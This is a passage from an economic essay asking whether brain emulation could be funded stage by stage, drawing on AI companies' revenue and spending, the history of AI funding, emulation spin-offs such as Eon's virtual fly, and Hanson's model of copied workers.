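The first factor on the right measures how far investors let the company outspend its sales. The second measures how much revenue follows a year later for each dollar of cost. For growth from 2024 to 2025, the two factors are 8.7 and 1.36, which multiply to nearly 12. If Anthropic had spent only its own revenue in 2024, and each dollar had still been followed by $1.36 of revenue a year later, sales would have grown by about a third instead of nearly twelvefold.

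Revenue per dollar of the previous year's costs has risen quickly. Each dollar of cost in 2023 was followed by 65 cents of revenue in 2024, and each dollar in 2025 was followed by $2.63 in the first nine months of 2026. This isn't a rate of profit, since the company must also pay the next year's costs. But it suggests why investors kept supplying money when sales covered a tenth of the costs.

Anthropic has also used up surprisingly little of its investors' money. The blogger thezvi calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Most of the spending this money is meant to support is still to come.

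OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. It had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to press reports collected in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Sales therefore covered a little under half of its operating costs. About 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, 8.5% of its weekly users.

Customers have paid machine-learning companies at each stage, but the companies have not passed profits on to their investors, so the premise that machine learning pays its funders at each stage needs qualifying. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not expect to pay a dividend in the foreseeable future. Early investors have made their money by selling shares to later ones, who paid about $2 billion for existing shares in the public offering. An investor in emulation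 could in principle profit in the same way after a successful milestone, but someone buying into an AI company has the advantage of seeing its sales.

### Run rates since 2023

AI companies usually describe their size by run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's figures to 2025 come from its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and Anthropic's come from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and from company announcements. The quarterly entries for 2026 are a quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

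| Date | OpenAI | Basis | Anthropic | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | company | about $0.1 billion | company |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | company | about $1 billion | company |
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion | company | about $9 billion | company |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about $27 billion | unnamed source | $46 billion | company accounts |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $40 billion | unnamed source | $68 billion | company accounts |
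| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion | told to investors, reported by unnamed sources | none published | |
| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | press report | none published | |

A fast-growing company's year-end run rate is well above the revenue it books that year. Anthropic booked $4.6 billion in 2025, about half its year-end run rate. In 2023 and 2024, the proportion was about 40%.

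The figure of $10 billion for OpenAI's third-quarter revenue comes from a person who described an investor call to Bloomberg (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, The Straits Times, 2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources for a higher figure, annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion in late September. If that meant monthly sales times twelve, OpenAI would have taken in $5.8 billion in September and only $4.2 billion in July and August together, less than it averaged over two months in the spring. The sources may instead have counted contracts that OpenAI had not yet billed, or passed on a forecast, since OpenAI was telling investors that it expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

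OpenAI had made no progress towards that target two months later, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its plan, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

The two companies' figures are not quite comparable. Both sell partly through cloud providers, which rent out computing power and software over the internet. Anthropic counts the full value of these sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them, as *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains. Anthropic's lead is therefore smaller than it appears in the table.

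### Why sales and data centres do not divide neatly

Most of the computing power belongs to other companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, together spent over $400 billion in 2025 on capital expenditure, meaning long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives a range of $720 billion to $740 billion for the year as of October, up from about $640 billion in January.

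OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $118 billion in the autumn. This is about 16% of the $730 billion invested, but the ratio doesn't measure how much AI earns per dollar of investment, because the two amounts belong to different companies and cover different periods.

A company that buys a chip uses it for several years. If everything the four firms bought in 2026 lasted five years, spreading the cost over that time would give a charge of $146 billion a year. This makes their current position look better than the simple division does, but each year's purchases add another charge. If the firms spent the same amount every year, the charges would reach the full $730 billion a year by the fifth year.

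Adding up the industry's revenue counts some money twice. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $55 on computing for every $100 it received from customers, and its cloud suppliers recorded their part of that $55 as revenue too. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own capital expenditure in those six months was only $482 million, compared with nearly $9 billion spent on computing and infrastructure.

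The four large firms also do much more with their equipment than rent it to AI companies. Meta, for example, uses it to choose advertisements and reports any extra income as advertising revenue. Some of Amazon's capital expenditure pays for warehouses. No published figure separates all this from AI.

### Who fills the gap

Comparing cash received with cash spent avoids some of these difficulties. In the first nine months of 2026, the four firms' operations brought in $498 billion and their capital expenditure was $496.7 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Fitzgerald puts their spending slightly higher, at over $515 billion. In the same months of 2025, their operations brought in $144 billion more than the firms invested.

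Until recently, the firms could pay for the data centres out of their own earnings, most of which came from older businesses such as search advertising, online shopping and office software. These established companies were using one product's profits to build another, and their shareholders had no direct say in the decision. This differs from revenue feedback in the strict sense, where revenue from AI products funds further AI development, and also from investors betting on future sales.

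Product revenue alone no longer pays for larger machine-learning systems. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026, while Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling securities and Meta $95 billion. Both companies have stopped buying back their own shares. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The same article cites a Bank of America estimate that capital expenditure could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027 and leave the big cloud companies about $163 billion short.

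OpenAI expects to depend on investors for years. It forecasts that it will spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, according to a company presentation seen by the Financial Times and described in CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). Revenue would rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030 and total $840 billion over the five years. Computing would cost $856 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026) reports $262 billion of other spending.

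On this plan, sales cover three-quarters of the costs. The remaining shortfall of $278 billion is very sensitive to the sales forecast. If revenue came in 20% below plan every year and OpenAI cut no spending, the shortfall would grow to $446 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and expects to have spent it by 2028.

Some investors are also suppliers. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to seven technology companies, including Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, which agreed to buy $10 billion each. Google also rents computing power to Anthropic, which expects to pay it up to $114.5 billion through 2033. Critics call this circular financing, because a supplier's investment can come back to it as sales. The supplier still takes a risk, because it has to build the data centres and would be left with them if Anthropic's customers disappeared.

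### How economic models treat the loop

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, released an economic model called GATE in 2025. In GATE, spending on chips and research increases the effective computing power available to AI, which lets AI automate a larger share of the tasks in the economy. Automation raises output, and a planner divides that output between consumption and investment in more chips, research and ordinary capital.

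GATE therefore contains a version of the loop, since the gains from partial automation help pay for the rest. But investment in the model depends on expected future output, not on this year's AI sales. The planner would pay for an AI that earned nothing for ten years if the eventual gains were large enough. With GATE's default settings, the planner invests far more at the start than companies do.

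The planner in GATE does not have to close a fund or worry that other investors will back out. It might also pay for brain emulation if the finished product were valuable enough. So GATE can show why AI might deserve enormous investment, but it leaves out the reasons private investors might prefer a project with early sales.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has described a much simpler method that uses revenue to predict when AGI will arrive. The forecaster chooses an annual revenue that AGI would plausibly earn, then extends the recent trend in AI revenue to find when it would reach that amount.

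Suppose the chosen level is $10 trillion, and revenue starts from the combined $118 billion of OpenAI and Anthropic. Revenue would reach that level in about four years if it tripled every year, or about six and a half years if it doubled. Raising the level to $50 trillion would add about a year and a half with tripling and more than two years with doubling.

This method uses revenue as a measure of what AI can do. The trend already includes any effect of past revenue on investment, but the calculation doesn't measure how strong that effect was. It would give the same date whether sales or governments had paid for every chip. Neither model, then, can show how much slower machine learning would have developed without products to sell, though the history of the field gives some indication.

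### When AI research lost its funding

Early AI research depended mostly on government funding and produced little that could be sold. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising US agencies, reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. The agencies then withdrew most of their support. Some readers already found garbled translations useful, but no company could make a profit from producing them. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical review of AI in 1973, and the main research council cut its AI funding to all but a few universities.

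In the 1980s companies bought AI products called expert systems, programs that followed rules collected from human specialists. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used one of them, XCON, to check orders, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Other companies sold specialised computers for running such programs. That market collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. Many buyers of expert systems also found the rules too expensive to maintain, and investors and governments lost interest again.

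Early revenue did not protect the field. Expert systems earned money, but spending more on them opened few new uses because specialists had to write separate rules for each one.

Neural networks had a similar problem in the 1990s. Researchers at Bell Labs built one that read handwritten amounts on cheques, and by the end of the decade it was reading more than a tenth of all cheques in the United States. The product succeeded, but a bank had no use for a network a thousand times larger, and machine learning remained a fairly small field.

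Advertising gave companies a better reason to keep improving their models. Google earns money when somebody clicks on an advertisement, so a slightly better prediction of who will click on what brings in more revenue from the same number of searches, however good the predictions already are. By the 2010s, Google, Facebook and others were earning large sums this way and employing many of the best researchers in the field.

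Google's translation service earned money less directly, because Google gives it away and benefits when people use its other products. But work on this modest product, paid for by a company with advertising profits, had an unexpected effect on the rest of the field. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published a new neural network design called the transformer, which they tested mainly on translation. Nearly all large language models now use it, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

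This is good evidence for the premise in its recent form. It also suggests that products help a technology develop only if building a better version brings in new money, a condition the premise omits. Translation and advertising met this condition, but cheque reading did not.

### OpenAI before it had much to sell

OpenAI is a counterexample, because it raised money for years before it sold a product. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its backers announced $1 billion in pledges, but it received only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investment but capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI released its first commercial product, paid access to a language model, in June 2020.

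OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in 2019 that the company had no idea how it would earn revenue. He said it had told investors that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system how to make money. An emulation company would have to make investors almost the same offer.

Investors will therefore sometimes fund a project whose payoff is distant and uncertain, and a few newer AI companies have since raised billions without offering a product. But Microsoft could also expect nearer-term benefits from investing in OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to run its work on Microsoft's cloud service and to make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling the technology. OpenAI had also published language models that could write passable paragraphs, so Microsoft could see possible products.

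Investments grew much larger once the products existed. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026, more than a hundred times Microsoft's first investment. Not all of the increase was due to sales, because the technology had also improved and AGI seemed closer. Still, the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019, when OpenAI had a promise of AGI but no revenue, would pay for only a little over four days of OpenAI's operating costs at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.

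Revenue matters most when a company needs tens of billions a year, because it then has to persuade pension funds and bond investors to fund it. A small company can rely on a few rich, enthusiastic backers.

### Whether investment has outrun revenue

Many investors suspect that companies are building too much, and their strongest argument concerns contracts. Anthropic has signed computing agreements worth about $630 billion, and Tully reports that it must pay 70% of this, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. That is about six and a half years of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Its customers have made no similar promise. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many customers can reduce their spending whenever they like, and that five of them supply about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

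OpenAI's run rate was flat for two months in the autumn, which is another warning sign because its plans depend on revenue growing almost tenfold by 2030. The period was short, but it came soon after the release of a much stronger model, when sales should have been easiest.

Investors' mood can also change for reasons that have little to do with any one company. In late October 2026, prospective buyers valued Anthropic at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion. After technology shares fell 6.4% on 5 November, they began to discuss $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, and some considered less, although nothing in Anthropic's accounts had changed. This is close to the financing risk that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf described, but Anthropic still raised the money, selling its shares above the price range it had first proposed.

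People who think the investment is justified reply that customers want more computing power than the companies can supply. Google's cloud revenue doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and revenue from Microsoft's Azure cloud service rose 48%, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Anthropic was paying extra for capacity at short notice, which would make no sense if capacity were plentiful. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late, not because demand was weak.

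The cloud figures are weaker evidence than they look, because AI companies are among the largest customers and pay partly with investors' money. Anthropic's own sales are more convincing. In the first half of 2025 it spent twice its revenue on computing, and a year later it spent 55% of a much larger revenue. Some of its customers are AI start-ups that also depend on investment, but they are unlikely to make up most of its 11,900 large accounts. This is good evidence that revenue can pay for Anthropic's current spending, but much weaker evidence that it can pay for the spending Anthropic has promised. For OpenAI, the evidence doesn't yet show that revenue can cover either without further growth.

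A collapse is therefore possible, but it would probably do much less damage to the field than the collapses of 1974 and 1987 did. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, it would have to cut its operating costs by about half once its cash ran out. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four large technology firms could cut their capital expenditure by two-thirds and still spend roughly what they did in 2024, when machine learning progressed rapidly. The data centres would still exist, and their owners would have good reason to rent them out cheaply.

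Such a collapse would slow machine learning without making an unfinished emulation any easier to sell. Investors short of cash would be even less willing to wait 20 years for a return.

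## What an unfinished brain emulation can be sold for

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom named several products that could come from emulation work, including software models of patients' bodies, virtual animals for testing drugs, computer chips modelled on the brain, and interfaces between nerves and machines. Companies now sell versions of most of these, but these sales alone do not refute the claim that an unfinished emulation earns almost nothing.

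A profitable spin-off can help pay for emulation, but it gives a company a reason to work on emulation only if the product requires a connectome or something else that few people outside the field would build. Even then, the company will stop at the version its customers want unless getting closer to emulation would earn more money.

| Product | Does it earn money? | Does it need a connectome? | Do earnings grow as emulation comes nearer? |
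|---|---|---|---|
| Medical body models | yes | no | no |
| Virtual test subjects | yes for some organs, not yet for the brain | only for the brain | yes, for brain drugs |
| Brain-inspired chips | a little | no | only if emulation projects buy them |
| Neural interfaces | yes | no | probably very little |
| Brain-scanning tools | some funding, few known sales | they produce it | partly |

### Body models and virtual animals

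Sandberg and Bostrom imagined doctors testing a treatment on a model of the patient before giving it to the patient. HeartFlow, an American company, sells something close to this. It uses a scan of a patient's heart to model the arteries that supply it and calculate whether a narrowing restricts blood flow. The company had revenue of about $126 million in 2024. Its model contains no neurons, and even a perfect emulation of the patient's brain would not improve it.

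The roadmap also expected high demand for virtual test animals because they would be faster and cheaper than live animals and might avoid some of the controversy over animal testing. In the same year, the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua as a substitute for animal trials of the software that controls insulin pumps. The simulator is a set of equations for how sugar and insulin move through the body of a person with diabetes. So regulators will accept a virtual test subject, but a useful one may need to represent only the organs that matter for the test.

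A company would need a virtual brain to test a psychiatric drug on a computer. Schons suggests that emulations could let researchers run some experiments, such as those in mental health research, on a computer before repeating them in animals. A virtual mouse brain would need a connectome, and drug companies would pay more for the virtual brain as it became more accurate. A virtual mouse brain is therefore the best candidate for a product that could fund emulation stage by stage.

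The early stages would probably be worth little. Most psychiatric drugs act on receptors, which electron microscope images do not show, and antidepressants usually take weeks to work. To predict their effects, a model would have to include much of the brain's chemistry and the way its connections change over time. Schons argues that any real emulation must include a wiring diagram, hormones and some cells other than neurons, accurate neural activity, and changes in wiring caused by that activity. No existing model has all of these. A drug company would also want to see the virtual mouse respond correctly to many drugs whose effects on real mice are known.

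Sales would therefore begin late in the mouse project, but well before anyone completed a human emulation. The programme's payoff would be near zero for a long time, rise when the mouse emulation worked, and rise again when the human one was finished.

### Chips and interfaces

Engineers have been building chips for neural networks for decades. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a 1996 design that could update 1.7 billion connections a second. By then interest in such chips had peaked, because they were expensive to develop and had too few other uses to cover the cost.

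SpiNNcloud, a company in Dresden, sells computers whose design descends from a machine built at the University of Manchester to simulate networks of neurons. Each chip has about 150 small processors, which send one another a short message when a simulated neuron spikes and can stay mostly idle the rest of the time. Its customers include Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and Leipzig University, which ordered a machine for drug discovery, and neither needs a brain map for its application.

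Emulation would create more demand for such hardware. Schons estimates that even the simplest model of every neuron in a mouse brain would need about 20 graphics processors, and a human brain about 20,000. These processors would spend most of their time moving data rather than calculating, so emulation projects would want a chip that avoided this problem. But the chipmaker's revenue would then come from those projects' budgets, so its sales would bring no new money into the field.

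The Biological Computing Company uses living neurons, so it does not have to map or simulate them. Its founders, two neurosurgeons, put data into a dish of brain cells in a form the cells could respond to, then analysed the cells' activity. Fortune's *Two neurosurgeons raised $25 million betting brain cells can someday outcompute silicon* (2026) reports that they want to offer an alternative to both silicon chips and transformers. One attraction is that brains use much less energy than silicon.

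Neural interfaces earn far more. The Australian company Cochlear takes in more than A$2 billion a year, mostly from implants that restore hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve. Other companies read signals from the nervous system. CTRL-labs made a wristband that turned these signals into computer commands, and Meta bought the company in 2019 for between $500 million and $1 billion, according to i-SCOOP's *Flourish AI*. Neuralink, which implants electrodes in the brain, raised $650 million in June 2025.

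Brain-computer interface companies don't need a connectome. They record signals while a person makes or attempts a movement, then train a machine-learning program to predict the movement from the signals. The program learns which patterns go with which intentions, and this works well enough without any information about how the neurons connect. The industry may help emulation, because better electrodes would give emulation researchers better recordings. But a company that sells a way to move a cursor has no reason to record from nearly every neuron in the brain.

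### Scanning tools and connectomes

Tools for making connectomes are the closest thing to emulation on the roadmap's list. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, and The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes his plan to use the same fast imaging across biology. $19 million is a substantial sum for this field, since Schons estimates that a complete mouse connectome would cost about $100 million with the newest methods. Some improvements made for other biologists would also make brain mapping cheaper. But kidney researchers have no use for software that traces neurons, and tracing has been the most expensive part of brain mapping.

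The owner of a partial connectome, or map of a brain's wiring, might try to sell access to it, as companies once sold drug makers access to partial genome data. But the organisations that make the best maps give them away. Google Research and the Janelia research campus published the wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord on 3 September 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls it the largest brain map to date.

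Within a day a graduate student, Evan Sinclair Smith, was running a model of its roughly 166,700 neurons inside the video game Minecraft. *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that other people soon had the fly playing Doom, parking a car and trading bitcoin. In such projects, somebody has to decide which neurons receive the game's signals and how to turn neural activity into moves, so the trades don't show that flies understand markets. The projects show how quickly people can build on a connectome without paying the people who made it.

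Sandberg and Bostrom thought that firms would be unlikely to pursue emulation unless they could expect to own what they developed. That condition already fails for fly connectomes. A company could keep a mouse connectome private, but it would have to pay for the whole map itself and compete with public projects working towards a free one.

### Eon's virtual fly

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, has come closest to presenting a partial emulation as a product. In March 2026 it released videos of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. Its co-founder Alexander Wissner-Gross called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", and its chief executive, Michael Andregg, called it "a real uploaded animal".

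Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The team combined several published models. For the brain, it used the Berkeley model of 2024, whose roughly 50 million connections come from an adult female fly. Each neuron follows a rule called leaky integrate-and-fire, which in its basic form is

τ dv/dt = −(v − v₀) + I(t).

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage, I(t) is the input from other neurons and τ determines how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, its voltage resets, and it raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons it connects to. The effect is larger when two neurons share more synapses. Whether it raises or lowers the voltage depends on which chemical the firing neuron probably releases, which other software had inferred from the microscope images.

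The body also came from earlier research. It has 87 joints, its shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly, and it moves in a physics simulator. The brain model and the body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. If a leg touches sugar, for example, the program activates the taste neurons that would respond in a real fly. Activity spreads through the brain model, and the program reads a few of the neurons that normally carry commands out of the brain. Two of them control turning and another controls forward speed. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, then turn these signals into leg movements.

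Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The comparison is reasonable, but the demonstration leaves out a lot. A fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from its brain to its nerve cord, and they work in groups. Eon used only a few of them and set by hand how strongly each should affect the body. Eon also included a model of the visual system, but admits that it was somewhat "decorative" because it hardly influenced what the virtual fly did. The virtual fly cannot learn, and it has no hormones or state corresponding to hunger, so it doesn't eat less after a meal as a real fly would.

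Specialists who spoke to The Verge were unimpressed, according to its report, which appears in Techyes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal wanted a technical report detailed enough for others to reproduce the work. Alexander Bates of Harvard Medical School wanted a comparison with real flies on clearly defined measures. Andregg had claimed "91% behavior accuracy", but Eon did not explain the figure in its account. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University objected that the model left out connection strengths and other essential details, and that the motor system was not an upload either. Andregg stood by his claim, saying that there were different levels of upload. He compared the fly to a minimum viable product, start-ups' term for the simplest version of a product that customers can try.

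*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on LessWrong, asks how the brain could have controlled the body without a model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Part of the answer is that the trained walking programs did the nerve cord's job. The male connectome released in September includes the nerve cord, so a later version could partly replace these programs with mapped wiring.

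Another group used a network based on the connectome of a nematode worm to control a virtual fly body, as The Transmitter reports in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. After training, the network moved the body convincingly, although worms have no legs. A reviewer of the group's paper, *The digital sphinx*, understood it mainly as a rebuttal of Eon's claims. The comparison is a little unfair to Eon, which took its brain model's connections from a fly and did not train them to produce the behaviour. Still, the result means that a video of a convincing fly cannot show whether the brain model is right.

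A customer who only wants a realistic virtual fly can get one without a connectome. Researchers at Janelia trained an artificial neural network on the movements of real flies and used it to control a detailed simulated body. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* reports that this fly can walk, fly and steer by sight, whereas Eon's cannot fly. Eon therefore needs customers who care whether a virtual fly's internal workings match a real fly's.

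Eon would also find it hard to keep competitors out. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes how a hobbyist, annoyed that the company had not released its code, rebuilt part of the demonstration in about three days. Eon describes the fly as a platform for research and demonstration. Even without customers, it might help the company raise money, as Bates acknowledged, and it is useful as a test of how to connect a brain model to a body. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) considers even this preliminary result worth celebrating.

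### What AI developers could take from it

Unfinished brain emulations might be very valuable, but mainly to AI developers. This possibility is related to the worry that brain research would lead to a brain-like AGI before anyone finished an emulation. An emulation project will understand some parts of the brain years before others, because some are much easier to study. Some regions are deeper than others, and a spike lasts about a millisecond, while the changes that store a memory can take hours or days.

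A human emulation needs nearly all of these parts to work together. An AI developer could benefit from just one, such as a rule that lets neurons learn from very few examples, and discard everything specific to a human being. AI companies also already have the engineers, computers and customers to use such a discovery right away. On this view, an unfinished emulation could be worth a great deal, but AI companies would earn the money instead of emulation companies.

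The people who make this argument have considered ways to prevent the transfer and think they are all weak. A project could work in secret, but employees leave, and rivals can learn a lot just from hearing that something is possible. It could try to copy the brain without understanding it, but it would still need working models of small pieces to test its methods. It could also emulate only the fast electrical signals and omit the slow processes behind learning. The result might behave like a person for half a minute, but it could not form lasting memories or new ideas. They think it would be about as useful as a large language model, which customers can already buy.

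The comparison with language models is especially bad for emulation's finances. In 1994, when Hanson imagined the first uploads, a program that could hold a short, sensible conversation would have been astonishing and easy to sell. Now an emulation company would have to offer something language models cannot do, so improvements in machine learning keep raising the standard a partial emulation must meet.

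The evidence that AI developers would benefit from partial emulations is thinner. Neuroscience has helped AI in the past. The designers of convolutional networks, which became the standard method for recognising images, drew on studies of the visual system in cats. But AI has since drawn less on neuroscience. The transformer came out of work on translation, and in Quanta Magazine's *AI is nothing like a brain, and that's OK* (2025), the historian Matthew Cobb says that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". Some neuroscientists now borrow from AI instead. *The neuroscience of transformers* (König and Negrello, 2026) uses the transformer as an analogy for how a column of the cortex might compute.

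Supporters of the argument accept that little has passed from neuroscience to AI so far, but they say this is because neuroscience has not got very far. They may be right, but this makes the argument hard to test until emulation is much more advanced. Sandberg and Bostrom made a more limited claim, that success in parts of the work could help AI if the cortex's small circuits and learning rules turned out to run efficiently as a general learning system. Nobody knows yet whether they would. The fly connectome has already raised hopes of this kind. Two users of the male fly model announced on X that they had found neurons that could let it navigate by rapidly changing the strengths of its synapses, which they said current language models do not do. Their claim is untested and a long way from producing a better language model.

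Investors seem to find it plausible that AI could be built on principles taken from the brain. Flourish, a start-up that wants to do this, raised $500 million in 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money. The company hopes its AI will use much less power than large language models do, and says that a server's graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain. Flourish intends to collect brain data at several scales to look for the brain's basic algorithm. This work overlaps with what emulation researchers want to do.

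The investment shows that private money is available for studying the brain long before the work is complete, provided that the goal is better AI, though it does not show that the study will succeed. It also suggests a correction to the premise that emulation pays almost nothing until it is nearly complete. Partial knowledge of the brain may be worth a lot, but it is difficult for an emulation company to get paid for it. Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers cannot judge what information is worth without seeing it, and once they have seen it they have no need to pay. A learning rule is a particularly clear example because it might fit on one page.

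AI companies may still pay for some of the work that emulation needs. Google Research already does, and a company like Flourish could pay for more recordings and maps. But such a company would have no reason to continue once it had found the algorithm it wanted, because capturing a particular brain's memories and habits would add nothing to its product. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that human-level AI would remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulation, although it could also speed up neuroscience and help people who wanted emulation for other purposes.

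### The mouse as a turning point

Some supporters of emulation think a single success would change investors' minds. They argue that if somebody uploaded even a rough mouse brain, governments and companies would recognise that human uploads were feasible. The remaining engineering would still be daunting, but everyone could see how much money there was to be made, and large investment would follow.

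Sceptics reply that people too readily assume a well-known idea will attract money. Large, novel engineering projects often struggle to raise funding, and even well-funded ones run late or fail. The sceptics cite molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines. Many people in government and industry heard about its enormous potential, but the huge investment its supporters expected never came.

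Supporters fairly reply that nobody ever demonstrated the more ambitious forms of nanotechnology. A working mouse emulation would be a demonstration, and the route from a mouse brain to a human brain is much clearer than the route from today's chemistry to factories that build things atom by atom. Supporters expect a mouse emulation to attract as much attention as Dolly, the sheep cloned in 1996. But Dolly also led many governments to ban human cloning, and an emulated mouse might provoke a similar reaction.

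Attention is a poor guide to whether a demonstration has succeeded. Millions of people had seen Eon's fly, and Elon Musk had admired it, before specialists had seen how it worked. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation, warns against "science by press release" in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* and asks the field to agree on what would count as success. Investors can pay for a milestone only if they can tell whether a company has reached it. They may soon face this problem, since Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, far sooner than Schons expects anyone to manage it.

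Sandberg and Bostrom thought major companies would probably need solid demonstrations of the key technologies and a plausible path to profit before investing. A convincing emulation of a mouse brain would provide the demonstrations, but much of the work needed to make a profit would remain, since a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons and researchers cannot record from it as freely.

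As a rough calculation, suppose that a human emulation would take another 12 years after a mouse emulation, which roughly fits Schons's dates, and that investors discount future money at 15% a year. If they gave the human project a 10% chance of success, each dollar invested would have to return more than $50 on success. If the mouse emulation raised that chance to 50%, about $11 would be enough. Even if success were certain, each dollar would have to return $5.35 because of the 12-year wait, which the mouse emulation would not shorten.

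Companies could earn some income by selling virtual mice to drug makers while a human brain emulation is still unfinished. These sales would help most if improvements to the mouse kept bringing in new customers and were also needed for a human brain. But once the mouse was good enough for drug makers' tests, a company might find it more profitable to develop a virtual rat.

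## What a finished brain emulation would earn

In the five-stage example, a large enough final prize made up for having nothing to sell along the way. Supporters of emulation have an enormous prize in mind. They expect emulations to do paid work, and people worldwide earn over $50 trillion a year from work.

Suppose an emulation company could keep 1% of that, or $500 billion a year, as profit. If investors expected to wait 20 years, discounted future money at 15% a year and gave the project a 10% chance of success, one year of this profit would still be worth about $3 billion to them today. But they would have to believe that the company could charge much more for an emulation's work than the work cost, and keep the difference.

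### A worker who can be copied

Hanson assumed in 1994 that AI would stay well short of human ability for a long time. Most of the world's wealth would then still be people's ability to work. An uploaded brain could do the same work, and each copy would be ready immediately, with no childhood or professional training to pay for.

His main example is an uploaded contract lawyer who is deciding whether to allow a copy of herself. The copy would start with no possessions, so it would have to borrow money for a computer and perhaps a robot body, but it could repay the loan from its wages. As long as lawyers earned enough to cover the repayments and a life the copy considered worth living, the lawyer and the lender would both have reason to make another copy. They would stop only when wages had fallen to the lowest level that any such lawyer would accept. By then, a large share of all contract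 lawyers might be copies of one person.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) extended this to the whole economy. Hanson told Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality* that the age begins once emulated people, or "ems", are cheap enough to displace humans in almost all jobs. Factories could then produce workers as fast as they produce machines, and he expected the economy to double every month or so. At one doubling a month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so even a tiny share of it would be a fortune. That share might not last long, since the era might be over in a year or two, as Hanson said in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*.

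The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book on the economics website Econlib, called the growth forecast its craziest claim. He pointed to bottlenecks such as zoning rules and natural resources, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. Caplan's objection is persuasive, but a modest share of today's wages would be enough to justify investing, even if the economy didn't double every month.

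### How competition divides the gain

The same copying that makes emulations valuable also drives down what they can earn. Hanson gave Gizmodo a formula for the wage in any type of job, which can be written as

w = h + T/N + e.

Here h is the cost of renting and running a copy's hardware, T is the cost of training one emulation for the job, N is the number of trained copies and e is the extra payment needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Suppose hardware for one copy's career costs $1 million and training costs $10 million. Each copy then has to earn at least $2 million over its career if ten copies share the training cost, but the minimum falls to $1,001,000 if 10,000 copies share it.

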